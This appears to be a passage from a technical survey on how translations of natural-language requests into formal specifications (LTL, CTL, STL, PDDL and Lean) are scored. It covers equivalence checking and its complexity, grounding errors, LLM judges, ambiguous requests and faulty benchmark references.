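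GinSign's high scores come from settings that were included in its training. *GinSign* also describes a test in which the model trained on two settings and grounded statements in the third. Its accuracy in choosing objects and places was still 94% to 97%, but F1 ranged from 61% to 73%. A model can have high accuracy and low F1 if it handles common items well and rare ones badly, so GinSign's performance in a completely new system is hard to predict.

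Grounded equivalence can also reject reasonable translations. The search-and-rescue vocabulary lists `injured_person`, `injured_victim` and `injured_civilian` as separate items. If a request mentions someone who is hurt, a model might reasonably choose any of them, but the checker accepts only the one in the reference.

### What this does to published accuracy figures

English and colleagues argue that published accuracies, which often exceed 90%, are inflated because the benchmarks assume that the grounding is already known. The figures in *GinSign* show that, on the warehouse tasks, the placeholder comparison passed all of Lang2LTL's formulas, including the 61.2% that were wrong when grounding was also checked (f = 1). For NL2TL, it passed about 98% of the wrong formulas. Lang2LTL also scored slightly higher than NL2TL on the placeholder comparison for these tasks, although NL2TL with GPT's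 help scored higher on grounded equivalence.

Near-perfect scores with placeholders may also overstate how well a translator handles new sentence structures, because a trained translator can learn VLTL-Bench's 43 templates. The general-purpose models that Bayat and colleagues tested scored only 62% to 76% on requirements from the same benchmark, even with placeholders.

Grounding is still difficult for newer models. Bayat and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.7 instructions for a simulated vehicle moving among coloured regions, and 48.4% of the model's formulas were correct, compared with 67.7% on the placeholder benchmark. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, so grounding may not account for the whole drop. When a translation was correct and the control software supported it, the software found a working controller 97.3% of the time, so translation was the main obstacle.

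A placeholder score is still a fair measure for a tool whose users supply the grounding themselves. For example, nl2spec is designed for requests that use names like "grant 0", which already correspond to basic statements. With GPT-4.1-mini, it correctly translated 88–92% of VLTL-Bench's placeholder sentences. When English and colleagues added automatic lifting and grounding so that it could start from ordinary sentences, its accuracy fell to 30–35%.

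## What equivalence checking costs in richer logics

Checking two LTL formulas for equivalence is hard in theory but usually quick in practice, so it helps to separate four costs:

- worst-case complexity, which describes how the time or memory grows on the hardest inputs
- running time on the specifications that people actually compare
- undecided cases, where the checker gives no verdict
- the human work of getting both specifications to use the same vocabulary

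Equivalence is decidable in LTL, where the main difficulty is often the vocabulary. In some richer languages, no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of specifications.

### What each kind of expression adds

First-order logic has the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", so it can state that every crate is on some pallet without listing the crates. If the crates and pallets are known in advance, a checker can replace "every" with a long "and" and "some" with a long "or", and equivalence stays decidable. Without a fixed list, equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair of formulas. Church and Turing independently proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether a formula is true in every interpretation, which is the same as deciding whether it is equivalent to `true`.

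A program can still confirm every equivalence, but it may run forever on a pair of formulas that differ. Gödel showed in 1929 that every formula that is true in all interpretations has a proof, so a program that lists all possible proofs will eventually find the one it needs. If only finite collections of objects count, as in a warehouse, a program can instead find every difference by trying collections of one object, two objects and so on. No program can confirm every equivalence in this case, because Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that none can list all the formulas that are true in every finite collection.

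LTL describes one trace at a time, so it can't express that a robot always *could* return to its base, whether or not it does. Computation tree logic (CTL) can, because it describes a tree of possible futures. Work by Fischer and Ladner (1979) and Emerson and Halpern (1985) implies that deciding equivalence in CTL is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. CTL\* allows any LTL formula inside a statement about possible futures. Deciding equivalence then becomes 2EXPTIME-complete, and the time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for formulas of length n. Vardi and Stockmeyer proved in 1985 that no algorithm can do better, and Emerson and Jutla gave a matching algorithm in 1988.

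Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) describes what a group of agents can guarantee whatever the others do. Adding strategies does not raise the worst-case complexity. Van Drimmelen showed in 2003 that ATL is EXPTIME-complete for a fixed set of agents, and in 2006 Walther and colleagues extended the result to any set. Schewe proved in 2008 that ATL\* is 2EXPTIME-complete, as *HyperATL* (2022) notes.

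Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits, so `F[0,30] p` means that p holds within 30 time units. If time moves in whole ticks, a checker can rewrite the limits using `X`. But a limit of 1,000 takes four digits to write and expands to a thousand `X`s, which makes equivalence checking EXPSPACE-complete (it can need exponential memory), as Alur and Henzinger showed in the early 1990s. In continuous time, exact delays such as "a reply comes exactly one second after each request" make equivalence undecidable. Any number of events can fit into one second, so a formula can require each second's events to repeat in the next second with small changes, and so describe a computer's memory step by step. Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) excludes exact delays but allows ranges such as "between one and two seconds". Alur, Feder and Henzinger proved in 1991 that checking equivalence in MITL is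 EXPSPACE-complete.

HyperLTL formulas compare several traces of the same system. Finkbeiner and Hahn (2016), in *Deciding Hyperproperties*, showed that complexity depends on how a formula quantifies over traces. Some formulas use only one kind of quantifier. For example, "any two runs with the same public input have the same public output" uses only "for all". Satisfiability for these formulas is PSPACE-complete, as in LTL, but equivalence is harder. The equivalence check combines one formula with the negation of the other, and negation turns "for all" into "there exists". The combined formula therefore contains both quantifiers, which raises the complexity to EXPSPACE.

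Some security requirements put "there exists" after "for all". Noninference, for example, requires that for every run there is another with the same public output and no secret input, so that an observer can't tell whether there was a secret. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) lists it among many properties of this form. Finkbeiner and Hahn proved that satisfiability is undecidable for such formulas. With the quantifiers in the opposite order, satisfiability is decidable but equivalence is not, because checking equivalence involves negating one of the formulas, which puts "for all" first again.

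| Language | Deciding equivalence in the worst case |
|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL and ATL | EXPTIME-complete |
| CTL\* and ATL\* | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| MTL with whole ticks | EXPSPACE-complete |
| MITL | EXPSPACE-complete |
| MTL in continuous time | undecidable |
| HyperLTL with one kind of quantifier | EXPSPACE-complete for each implication |
| HyperLTL with both kinds | undecidable in general |
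| First-order logic | undecidable, but a search eventually confirms every equivalence |
| First-order logic over finite collections | undecidable, but a search eventually finds every difference |

### Why equivalence in HyperLTL is undecidable

The proof uses Turing machines, which are simple model computers. Each has a head that moves along an endless tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every machine, whether it halts when started on a blank tape. An algorithm for HyperLTL equivalence could be used to tell this, so no such algorithm exists.

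A trace can describe a machine's complete configuration at one step of its run. The first state of the trace gives the symbol in the first cell, the second state gives the symbol in the second cell, and so on. The state for the cell under the head also records the machine's internal mode. For any machine, one can then write a HyperLTL formula with three requirements:

1. Some trace describes the starting configuration.
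2. For every trace, there is a trace that describes the configuration one step later.
3. No trace describes a halted configuration.

`G` and `X` are enough to express the second requirement because one step changes the tape only near the head. Each cell's new content depends only on the old content of that cell and its two neighbours.

If the machine runs forever, the set of all the configurations it reaches meets the three requirements. If it halts, no set can meet all three, because any set that meets the first two must contain the starting configuration and every later one, including the halted one, which violates the third. The formula is therefore equivalent to `false` exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could always decide equivalence would also decide halting.

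Tools can still settle some pairs. *MGHyper* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and Hans, 2019) presents a program that checks whether two formalizations of the same property are equivalent and builds a counterexample if they are not. But *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* is Even Harder* (2023) proves that no search can be guaranteed to find every satisfiable formula. A search of this kind works for finite sets of traces that end in a repeating loop. It would fail on the formula above for a machine that keeps using more tape, because that machine has infinitely many configurations.

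### Planning with and without numbers

Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. Planners still do well in many domains. According to *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011), Bylander attributed this to domain-specific methods. Planetarium's 12-millisecond comparisons also rely on domain-specific rules. However, *The Universal PDDL Domain* (2024) constructs domains for which no specialised algorithm is more efficient than one that works for every domain.

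Helmert showed in 2002 that the existence of a plan is undecidable when numbers are unrestricted. If actions can add 1 to a number, subtract 1 and test for zero, a planning problem with two such numbers can simulate a machine with two counters. Minsky had shown in the 1960s that such a machine can perform any computation. Each action carries out one instruction, and the goal `halted` has a plan only if the program halts. Equivalence is undecidable too, because `halted` is equivalent to an impossible goal exactly when the program never halts. Limiting the numbers can make both problems decidable. For example, a fuel level restricted to whole litres from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values, so the number of states stays finite.

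### Comparing whole planning domains

Planetarium compares problem files that share a domain file. When a model also writes the domain file, a checker has to compare the actions, and the result should hold for any set of objects. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) defines a domain's reach set as all pairs of states in which a legal sequence of actions leads from the first to the second. Two domains are functionally equivalent if some one-to-one renaming of their predicates gives them the same reach set for every set of objects.

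D-VAL first uses a planner to find and remove redundant actions, such as one that picks up a block and stacks it in a single step. It then uses the SMT solver Z3 to search for a renaming that matches each remaining action in one domain with an action in the other that has the same preconditions and effects. If such a renaming exists, the domains are equivalent.

If there is none, the domains may still be equivalent when several actions have the same kind of effect. In the Elevator domain, for example, `up` and `down` both change only the lift's position. Another domain could combine them into one action without changing which states are reachable, but the actions would no longer match one to one. In such domains, D-VAL can confirm equivalence but cannot rule it out.

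Shrinah and colleagues tested the tool on 75 pairs, each consisting of a domain from a planning competition and an altered version. It found 29 pairs equivalent and 31 different, and could not decide the other 15. No comparison took more than 43 seconds. Those 15 comparisons all finished within five seconds, so more time would not have helped.

The researchers had expected three of the 29 equivalent pairs to differ. In two, they had swapped variables that turned out to be interchangeable. In the third, they had deleted a randomly chosen action from a domain about hiking, but three other actions could do the same job in sequence. D-VAL's definition of equivalence therefore ignores plan length, which matters if the user wants the shortest plan. A stricter definition, which the survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) calls operational equivalence, requires two domains to agree on which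 action sequences are valid plans. The hiking pair would not meet this definition.

The two domains must also have the same number of predicates, with matching numbers of arguments, and people may have to edit the files to make them match. Shrinah and colleagues compared a transport domain with Mystery, a copy whose designers had disguised the names. D-VAL matched `craves` to `at` automatically, but only after the researchers had split each of those predicates into two, one for vehicles and one for cargo, and turned several of Mystery's facts into types. A language model that chooses its own predicates could easily create more of this work.

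Other methods avoid proving equivalence for every set of objects. *Theory Alignment via a Classical Encoding of Regular Bisimulation* merges two planning models into one planning problem to test whether every step in one has a counterpart in the other. The test covers only the problem file supplied with each domain. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) adapts Oswald and colleagues' exchange of plans, which covers only a set of test problems. One can also count the fewest changes needed to make two domains identical apart from names. This count measures how much editing a domain needs, but a single change can reverse the meaning of an action.

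### Time limits and bounded horizons

Evaluators can set a time limit on a search that might never finish. An SMT solver then has three possible answers: the specifications are equivalent, they differ, or the result is "unknown". The limit doesn't make the definite answers less reliable, but it increases the number of unknowns, and a pair that gets a verdict on a fast computer may not get one on a slow computer. Simple formulas may produce no unknowns, as when Z3 settled every comparison of Texas statutory rules in under a second.

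Evaluators can also search only traces up to a fixed length. If the basic statements are either true or false, this search always finishes, and any difference it finds is real. But it can miss differences that appear only in longer traces. Suppose the request is "reach the dock within 20 steps" and the model writes `F dock`, which omits the deadline. A search limited to ten steps finds no difference because the deadline hasn't passed by then. Evaluators will accept some wrong translations if they count "no difference found" as a pass, and reject some correct ones if they count "unknown" as a failure.

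### Matching trees in signal temporal logic

In signal temporal logic (STL), the formula

`F[0,1800](altitude > 3048 and speed >= 102.89)`

means that within half an hour an aircraft is above 10,000 feet and flying at 200 knots or more, with the units converted to seconds, metres and metres per second. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, graded such translations by comparing syntax trees. Their program ignores the order of the parts joined by "and" or "or", and allows a small tolerance in numbers. Otherwise the trees have to match, so it rejects `F[0,5] F[0,5] p` when the reference is `F[0,10] p`, although the two are equivalent when time moves in whole steps.

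Ye and colleagues also had people check 100 randomly chosen translations in each language of their benchmark, English and Chinese. The table shows the English results. Tree matching covered the whole test set.

| Translator | Tree matching | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% |

ReasonSTL was almost twice as accurate as Claude when measured by tree matching, but the human check showed no difference between them. With samples of 100, each human figure could be off by about ten percentage points, which is too little to explain Claude's 27-point gap. ReasonSTL's training rewarded it for matching the reference trees, so it had learned how the references were written, whereas Claude had seen only instructions and a few examples.

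Differences in names and numbers explain little of Claude's low score. When Ye and colleagues replaced all conditions, thresholds and time limits with placeholders, the score rose only to 28%. Most of the mismatched outputs must have had a differently shaped tree or failed to follow the required format.

This compromise isn't necessary in theory. In Ye and colleagues' version of STL, time moves in whole steps and every temporal operator has a finite limit, so each formula concerns a finite number of moments. An SMT solver could therefore decide equivalence in principle, at least for simple comparisons like those in the aircraft formula. But a half-hour limit expands into 1,801 copies of the condition, and nested limits multiply the number of copies, so the solver might well time out on large formulas.

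### Two-way proofs in Lean

Lean statements can draw on a large library of mathematics, and no algorithm can decide whether any two of them are equivalent. Evaluators therefore try to prove each statement from the other. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, introduced a metric of this kind called BEq+. It uses a fixed list of proof strategies and needs neither a language model nor a graphics processor. In each direction, it goes through these steps until one succeeds:

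1. Look for a one-line proof that uses the other statement.
2. Match the conclusions of the two statements, then try to prove that the assumptions of one follow from those of the other.
3. Derive the other statement's conclusion as an intermediate fact, then try to finish the proof from there.

On 3,752 human-labelled pairs, BEq+ had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 48.3%. It accepted about 11 of the 2,610 wrong translations (f ≈ 0.004) but failed to confirm more than half of the correct ones. An earlier metric, BEq, which uses a language model to look for proofs, had lower recall on a small sample from the same source. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* reports that BEq confirmed 8 of 49 correct translations and accepted no wrong ones.

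BEq+ counts a translation as wrong whenever it fails to prove equivalence, which lowers scores considerably. Poiroux and colleagues judged 31.0% of GPT-4o's translations correct by hand, but BEq+ scored them at 18.5%. When they generated 50 translations of each statement and selected one, accuracy rose to 45.1% by hand and 23.4% by BEq+, so BEq+ detected about a third of the improvement. It was better at ranking systems, and its ranking of 65 combinations of model and method was close to the human one, with a Kendall correlation of 0.872 (1 means identical).

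A stronger prover would find more of the missing proofs, but it would also accept more wrong translations. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) explain why in *SemantEq*, using the statements "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Lean's library contains proofs of both. To prove that the first implies the second, a prover can ignore the first and use the library's proof of the second. It can prove the converse the same way. A perfect prover would therefore treat all provable statements as equivalent.

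Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*. With help from GPT-5.6 Luna, BEq+ confirmed 68.9% of equivalent pairs, up from 60.7%. False acceptances rose from 2 to 16 out of 2,236, which is still low. But on 50 pairs of unrelated provable statements, BEq+ accepted 94% to 96%, depending on the prover. Its high precision on ordinary translations depends partly on its limited ability to find proofs.

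Several researchers have therefore restricted which proofs count. In *ProofBridge* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro first tries a proof command that succeeds only if the two statements become identical once Lean unfolds their definitions, then tries a limited amount of further reasoning. Li and colleagues allow only certain steps, such as logical rearrangement and rewriting with equations from the library, and check that the finished proof uses the other statement. Their search takes a median of two seconds per pair and confirmed 65.4% of 407 equivalent pairs. With almost nine times as much processor time, it confirmed at most three more pairs, so the undecided cases mostly needed steps that the search could not take.

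When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the proofs instead, the inspection accepted 81.1% of the equivalent pairs. It also rejected all 104 non-equivalent pairs, even though the model had proved both directions for more than 40 of them under two of the four prompts. That result is partly circular, because these pairs were originally labeled equivalent and Li and colleagues reviewed most of them because their own tools had not accepted them. A person made each final decision, but pairs chosen this way can't show how often the inspection wrongly accepts a non-equivalent pair.

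Yu, Wu and colleagues compare the assumptions and conclusions of the two statements separately. Their tool, ACE, reports a pair as equivalent or different only when it has a proof or the structures can't match, and otherwise as inconclusive. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the prover, it confirmed 58.6% of the pairs that reviewers considered equivalent, left 9.5% inconclusive and called 31.9% different. The "different" verdicts are correct under ACE's definition of equivalence, which is stricter than the reviewers'. For instance, ACE does not treat "if P then Q" and "if not Q then not P" as equivalent.

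### How to score undecided cases

Suppose two translators each translate the same 200 requests, and a checker leaves some of the translations undecided. An evaluator can count those as wrong, drop them, or send them to an LLM judge. The judge here passes 90% of correct translations and 30% of wrong ones, as in Lee and colleagues' example. The last four rows show the results if 70% or 20% of the undecided translations are correct.

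| | Translator A | Translator B |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 100 | 90 |
| Proved different | 80 | 60 |
| Undecided | 20 | 50 |
| Score if undecided cases count as wrong | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Score without the undecided cases | 55.6% | 60.0% |
| Judge's score, 70% correct | 57.2% | 63.0% |
| True accuracy, 70% correct | 57.0% | 62.5% |
| Judge's score, 20% correct | 54.2% | 55.5% |
| True accuracy, 20% correct | 52.0% | 50.0% |

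Translator A is ahead if undecided cases count as wrong, and B is ahead if the evaluator drops them. The judge is accurate to within about half a point when most undecided translations are correct. When most are wrong, it overestimates B by 5.5 points and ranks B first, although A is better. Without a judge, the checker shows only that A's accuracy is between 50% and 60% and B's is between 45% and 70%. Readers can work out these ranges if the evaluator publishes all three counts, and an expert can narrow them by labelling some of the undecided cases.

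The best way to treat undecided pairs depends on why the checker failed. Shrinah and colleagues expected all 15 of D-VAL's undecided pairs to be different. If they were, counting them as wrong gives the true share of equivalent pairs, 29 out of 75 (39%), while dropping them gives 29 out of 60 (48%). With ACE and GPT-5.6 Luna, reviewers judged about 22% of the inconclusive pairs equivalent, compared with 23% of all pairs, so dropping them would hardly have changed the share of equivalent pairs. Dropping undecided pairs makes no sense for BEq+, which never proves that two statements differ, because only accepted pairs would remain and every translator would score 100%.

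Evaluators can also exclude cases instead of reporting them as undecided. Rosa and colleagues report semantic equivalence only for the planning domains that their checker supports, so those scores don't show how well the models translate problems in other domains.

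## Ambiguous requests and faulty references

A proof of equivalence shows that a generated specification matches its reference. To conclude that the specification is also faithful, an evaluator has to make three further assumptions:

1. The request has only one meaning.
2. The reference expresses that meaning.
3. Each name refers to the same thing in both specifications.

If all three hold, an equivalence check accepts exactly the faithful specifications. The table shows what can happen when one of them fails.

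| Failed assumption | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | the specification and the reference share a reading that the user didn't intend | the specification expresses another reasonable reading |
| Correct reference | the specification repeats the reference's mistake | the specification is right and so differs from the reference |
| Matching names | one name refers to two different things | two names refer to the same thing |

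Problems with names include the grounding errors in robot commands and the type declarations that counted as errors in Planetarium. Evaluators can often prevent these problems by giving the model a fixed vocabulary. The other two assumptions are harder to guarantee because they depend on what the user means.

### Requests that leave details open

One early way to handle vague requests was to grade each translation by both a loose and a strict criterion. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, where GPT-3.5 models turned English instructions into PDDL goals. In Blocks World, the loose criterion required only the right order of blocks, while the strict one also required the goal to state that the bottom block is on the table and the top block is clear. The short goal in the tower example would meet the loose criterion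 but fail the strict one, although it means the same as the full goal.

For household tasks, Xie and colleagues wrote loose and strict rules for each instruction. The loose rules required the goal to contain the necessary facts, and the strict rules also prohibited unnecessary ones.

| Instruction | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit commands, such as "Put a sliced apple on the plate" | 100% | 100% |
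| "Set the table for two persons" | 100% | 100% |
| "Put the ice-cream where it belongs" | 80% | 75% |
| "Prepare a meal" | 90% | 60% |
| "Clean up the kitchen" | 90% | 35% |

The model made 20 attempts at each of the four vague instructions. For the kitchen instruction, 18 of its goals passed the loose test and 7 passed the strict one. Whether the 11 that passed only the loose test were wrong depends on what the user counts as cleaning up, and the strict rules reflect the researchers' view.

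A request can also leave out something the user takes for granted. When told to put one book next to another without moving the second, the model almost always got it right. Without that restriction, it wrote goals that moved both books to the same place. Xie and colleagues call these goals technically correct but unexpected.

### Requests with several readings

If a request has only a few distinct readings, a benchmark can list them all. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* does this for some of its 1,100 requirements, which two experts wrote and translated into ATL or ATL\*. One of them is "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." If `<<A>>` means that the agents in A can guarantee what follows, the two reference formulas for three rovers are, in shortened form:

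- **Separate guarantees:** `<<Rover1>> G(not hazard1) and <<Rover2>> G(not hazard2) and <<Rover3>> G(not hazard3)`
- **Joint guarantee:** `<<Rover1, Rover2, Rover3>> G(not hazard)`

The joint guarantee is weaker in one respect, because the rovers may have to coordinate to keep it. A model's answer counts as correct only if it includes both formulas.

Of the 218 test requirements, 31 have more than one reading. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 got 68% of these right, compared with 88% of the rest. The best fine-tuned open model, Qwen-Coder-7B, got 63% of the ambiguous requirements and 88% of the rest right. Because there are only 31 ambiguous requirements, the 68% and 63% figures could each be off by about 17 percentage points.

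This rule tests whether a model notices an ambiguity, which is useful if the user can then choose between the readings. It does not measure how often a user who receives a single formula gets the right one. A model that always chose the reading the user had in mind would score zero on these items.

People can also disagree about which readings belong on the list. "Every rover" followed by "it" normally describes each rover separately, so many readers would probably reject the joint guarantee. The paper's appendix explains the ambiguity in yet another way, as whether the rovers all avoid the same area or possibly different ones, which is not the difference between separate and joint guarantees.

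### An LLM judge in place of an equivalence check

As in Tagliaferro and colleagues' work, an LLM judged every output in this benchmark that wasn't an exact match. The benchmark paper gives two reasons for not checking equivalence formally. Language models choose their own names for agents and conditions, so there is no shared model of the system for comparing the generated and reference formulas. Deciding equivalence in ATL\* also takes a lot of computation.

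Neither reason rules out a formal check. Two formulas are equivalent if they agree in every possible system, so a checker doesn't need a particular system. It does need a mapping between the formulas' names, but a language model could supply that, and a solver could then check equivalence. Formulas translated from single sentences might be quick to check, as in LTL, even though the worst case is slow.

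The judges also made many mistakes. Two experts labelled 598 outputs, a sample chosen to over-represent cases where the judges disagreed. Llama-3.3-70B, the best of six judges, agreed with the experts on 81.8% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). GPT-5.4 agreed on 56.9%, with a kappa of 0.24. The choice of judge can therefore substantially change a translator's score. GPT-5.4's translations scored 85.6% when Llama judged them and 63.4% when GPT-5.4 did.

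Most of this disagreement was about names. For example, the stricter judges rejected `patient_discharged` where the reference had `discharged`. Among labelled outputs that Llama accepted and both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 rejected, the experts agreed with Llama 160 times and with the GPT models 26 times.

Some false rejections occur because the judges' instructions tell them to reject logically equivalent rewrites. A judge that follows them will reject a formula that has `(not p) or q` in place of `p implies q`, or `true U p` in place of `F p`, although a solver would accept both.

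The experts' labels are not entirely reliable either. One request included the condition that "the case will remain open until the resolution is confirmed", which corresponds to `open U confirmed`. The model wrote its "until" conditions the wrong way round, as in `confirmed U open`. That formula is true if the case is open now, even if nobody ever confirms a resolution. All six judges and one of the experts rejected the output, but after discussion both experts accepted it.

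### Letting the user choose the reading

Another approach is to ask the user. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) shows which part of the LTL formula came from which phrase of the request. It queries a language model several times, displays the most common translation of each phrase and offers the alternatives in a menu. The user can add, delete or edit these pairs of phrase and translation. The tool then includes them in the next prompt as given, and the cycle repeats until the user approves the formula.

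One of their test sentences was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." It has at least three readings:

| Formula | When b must hold after a |
|---|---|
| `G(a implies X X b)` | two steps later |
| `G(a implies (b or X b))` | at the same moment or one step later |
| `G(a implies (X b and X X b))` | at both of the next two steps |

The tool chose the first, but the expert who wrote the sentence meant the second. Changing the translation of "b must hold in the next two steps" to `b or X b` was enough to get the intended formula.

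Some grammatical ambiguities don't affect the meaning. Cosler and colleagues also use the sentence "a holds until b holds or always a holds" and suggest that the user add brackets to resolve the ambiguity. But the two possible readings, `(a U b) or G a` and `a U (b or G a)`, are equivalent, so the user doesn't have to choose. An equivalence check could remove such questions before the user sees them.

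Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult, at least 9 of them ambiguous. The tool translated 16 correctly at first (44.4%) and 31 after up to three rounds of editing (86.1%). A translation counted as correct only if it matched the expert's intended reading, so some of the initial failures may have been reasonable translations. The improvement shows that edits can steer the tool to a known formula. It is weaker evidence that ordinary users would arrive at the right formula, because the researchers already had the experts' formulas, while a user has to understand LTL to see that `b or X b` is what they want.

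Rewording the request can help too. In the surveys for *Little Tricky Logic*, some students translated "Blue will turn on" as `(not blue) and F blue`, which requires the light to be off at first. The researchers had meant only `F blue`. Reasonable but unintended readings like this accounted for 18 answers in the 2021 student survey. After the researchers clarified some of the questions, only one of 113 answers in the next two surveys reflected such a reading.

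### Mistakes in the references

People usually write the references, and they often make mistakes in LTL. *Little Tricky Logic* measured how often students and researchers translated correctly from English to LTL and from LTL to English.

| Group | Wrong when translating English into LTL | Wrong when translating LTL into English |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
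| Students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

These rates are probably higher than for typical requirements, because most of the questions had confused earlier students. The researchers were also unpaid, and their answers did not get the checking that a published benchmark might. But reviewing a formula requires reading it, and people also made mistakes when reading formulas.

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a `G`. For example, the elevator formula `G(call implies F arrive)` covers only a call made at the first moment if its outer `G` is missing. When reading formulas, half of the 2021 students failed to see that `x U y` requires y to happen eventually. A reviewer who made the same mistake could approve a reference that requires too much.

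Cosler and colleagues' test set appears to contain such errors. Its reference for "not a holds at most two timestamps" is `not G(not(a and X a))`, which is equivalent to `F(a and X a)`. A trace in which a holds for two moments and then never again satisfies that formula, but the request forbids it. A sentence about allowing two moments to recover has the same reference. These were two of the five sentences that the tool never translated "correctly", so at least part of its remaining error rate may be due to faulty references.

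In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled a much larger collection of 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, many of which language models had translated from another language. To look for faults, they inspected five randomly chosen tasks for each language and source in which a model had written a program and proved that it met the specification. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations.

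These rates may not hold for the whole collection. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably over-represented among the successes, while specifications that no program can satisfy cannot appear there at all. Bursuc and colleagues point out that a faulty specification is still a valid programming task, though not the one they intended. But it would be a bad reference for grading translations, because the evaluator would fail models that translated the request correctly.

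### Proving equivalence to a hidden reference

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is one of the strictest tests of this kind, with 161 programming problems. A model reads an English description and writes a specification in Lean without seeing the reference specification. It must then prove that its specification is equivalent to the reference. In a second stage, it must write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. The model's specification and the reference take the same inputs in the same form, which avoids most problems with names.

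In the simplest example, the request is to add two integers. The reference requires `result - x - y = 0`, while a model wrote that the result equals `x + y`. Exact match would reject the model's version, but a short proof shows that the two conditions are equivalent. At first, the best system completed the specification stage for only 3 of the 161 problems (1.9%), although 76% of its specifications compiled.

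People wrote the references by hand, spending an average of 25 minutes on each and another 15 minutes reviewing one another's work. A year later, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used three AI agents to audit the 161 references and found arguable errors in 80. Another 13 requests had reasonable readings that differed from the reference. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

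The table shows how much this affected the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the strongest of the three agents, over three runs. A specification counts as valid if the agent compared it with the reference and judged it a reasonable reading of the request.

| | Valid | Proved equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| All 161 problems | 98.8% | 41.6% |
| The 80 problems with sound references | 97.5% | 81.3% |

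Excluding the faulty references reduces the gap from 57 percentage points to 16. The first column is less certain than the second because it relies on the agent's judgement, although the researchers inspected its work. Asking Claude for several readings at once closed little of the remaining gap. For 105 problems without a match in the previous run, Claude wrote 290 candidate specifications, and only 15 were equivalent to the reference.

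Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contained slips in writing Lean, such as missing brackets. In 15 of them, the writer used "and" where the meaning called for "if ... then". Suppose the request is to return the largest number in a list. A correct reference could require that if the list is not empty, the output is its largest number. With "and", the reference requires that the list is not empty *and* the output is its largest number. No program can satisfy that, because the input may be an empty list.

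References like this can also produce false acceptances. CLEVER's equivalence theorem states that a program meets one specification on all inputs if and only if it meets the other. If no program can meet either specification, the theorem is true regardless of their content. Sosso and colleagues found two proofs of this kind. They suggest comparing the specifications on each input separately, or requiring a program that provably meets each one.

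Simpler metrics can also produce meaningless high scores. In four examples from *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), translations got a perfect score for matching the reference's function signature because the evaluator had extracted no features from either the translation or the reference.

### Stronger and weaker specifications

An almost correct specification fails an equivalence check just as a completely wrong one does. Testing each direction of entailment separately, as the two satisfiability checks do for LTL, gives a finer score. This distinguishes a specification that is stronger than the reference, and so forbids too much, from one that is weaker and permits too much.

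Whether a formula that is too strong does more harm than one that is too weak depends on how it is used. In the visiting example, adding `(not b) U a` to the reference makes it stronger. A robot that follows the stronger formula still satisfies the reference, but it may take a longer route or find no route at all. The weaker formula `F a and F b` lets the robot visit the places in the wrong order. In program verification, the verifier may miss a bug if the specification is too weak, or reject a good program if it is too strong. In a monitor for a running system, a formula that is too strong causes false alarms, and operators may start to ignore the monitor if there are enough of them.

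A stronger precondition instead weakens the contract as a whole, because it covers fewer inputs. A score for strength also needs a satisfiability check, because `false` entails every reference.

*VERINA* (2025), another Lean benchmark, reports the two directions separately as soundness and completeness. A sound postcondition allows only results that the reference allows, and a complete one allows all of them. The evaluator first asks a language model to prove each property and uses tests if the model fails. In practice, the scores depend almost entirely on the tests, which classed more than 40% of specifications as both sound and complete, while the proofs succeeded in fewer than 4% of cases.

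Sosso and colleagues' audit shows that a single verdict can hide how a specification differs from the reference. In the first run, 22 of Claude's specifications were reasonable readings that didn't match the reference. Of these, 15 were stronger than the reference, 1 was weaker and 6 were neither. For GPT-5.4, 4 were stronger and 12 were weaker. CLEVER's scoring marks all of these specifications as failures, even though a program that meets one of the 15 stronger ones also meets the reference, while a program that meets one of the 12 weaker ones may not.
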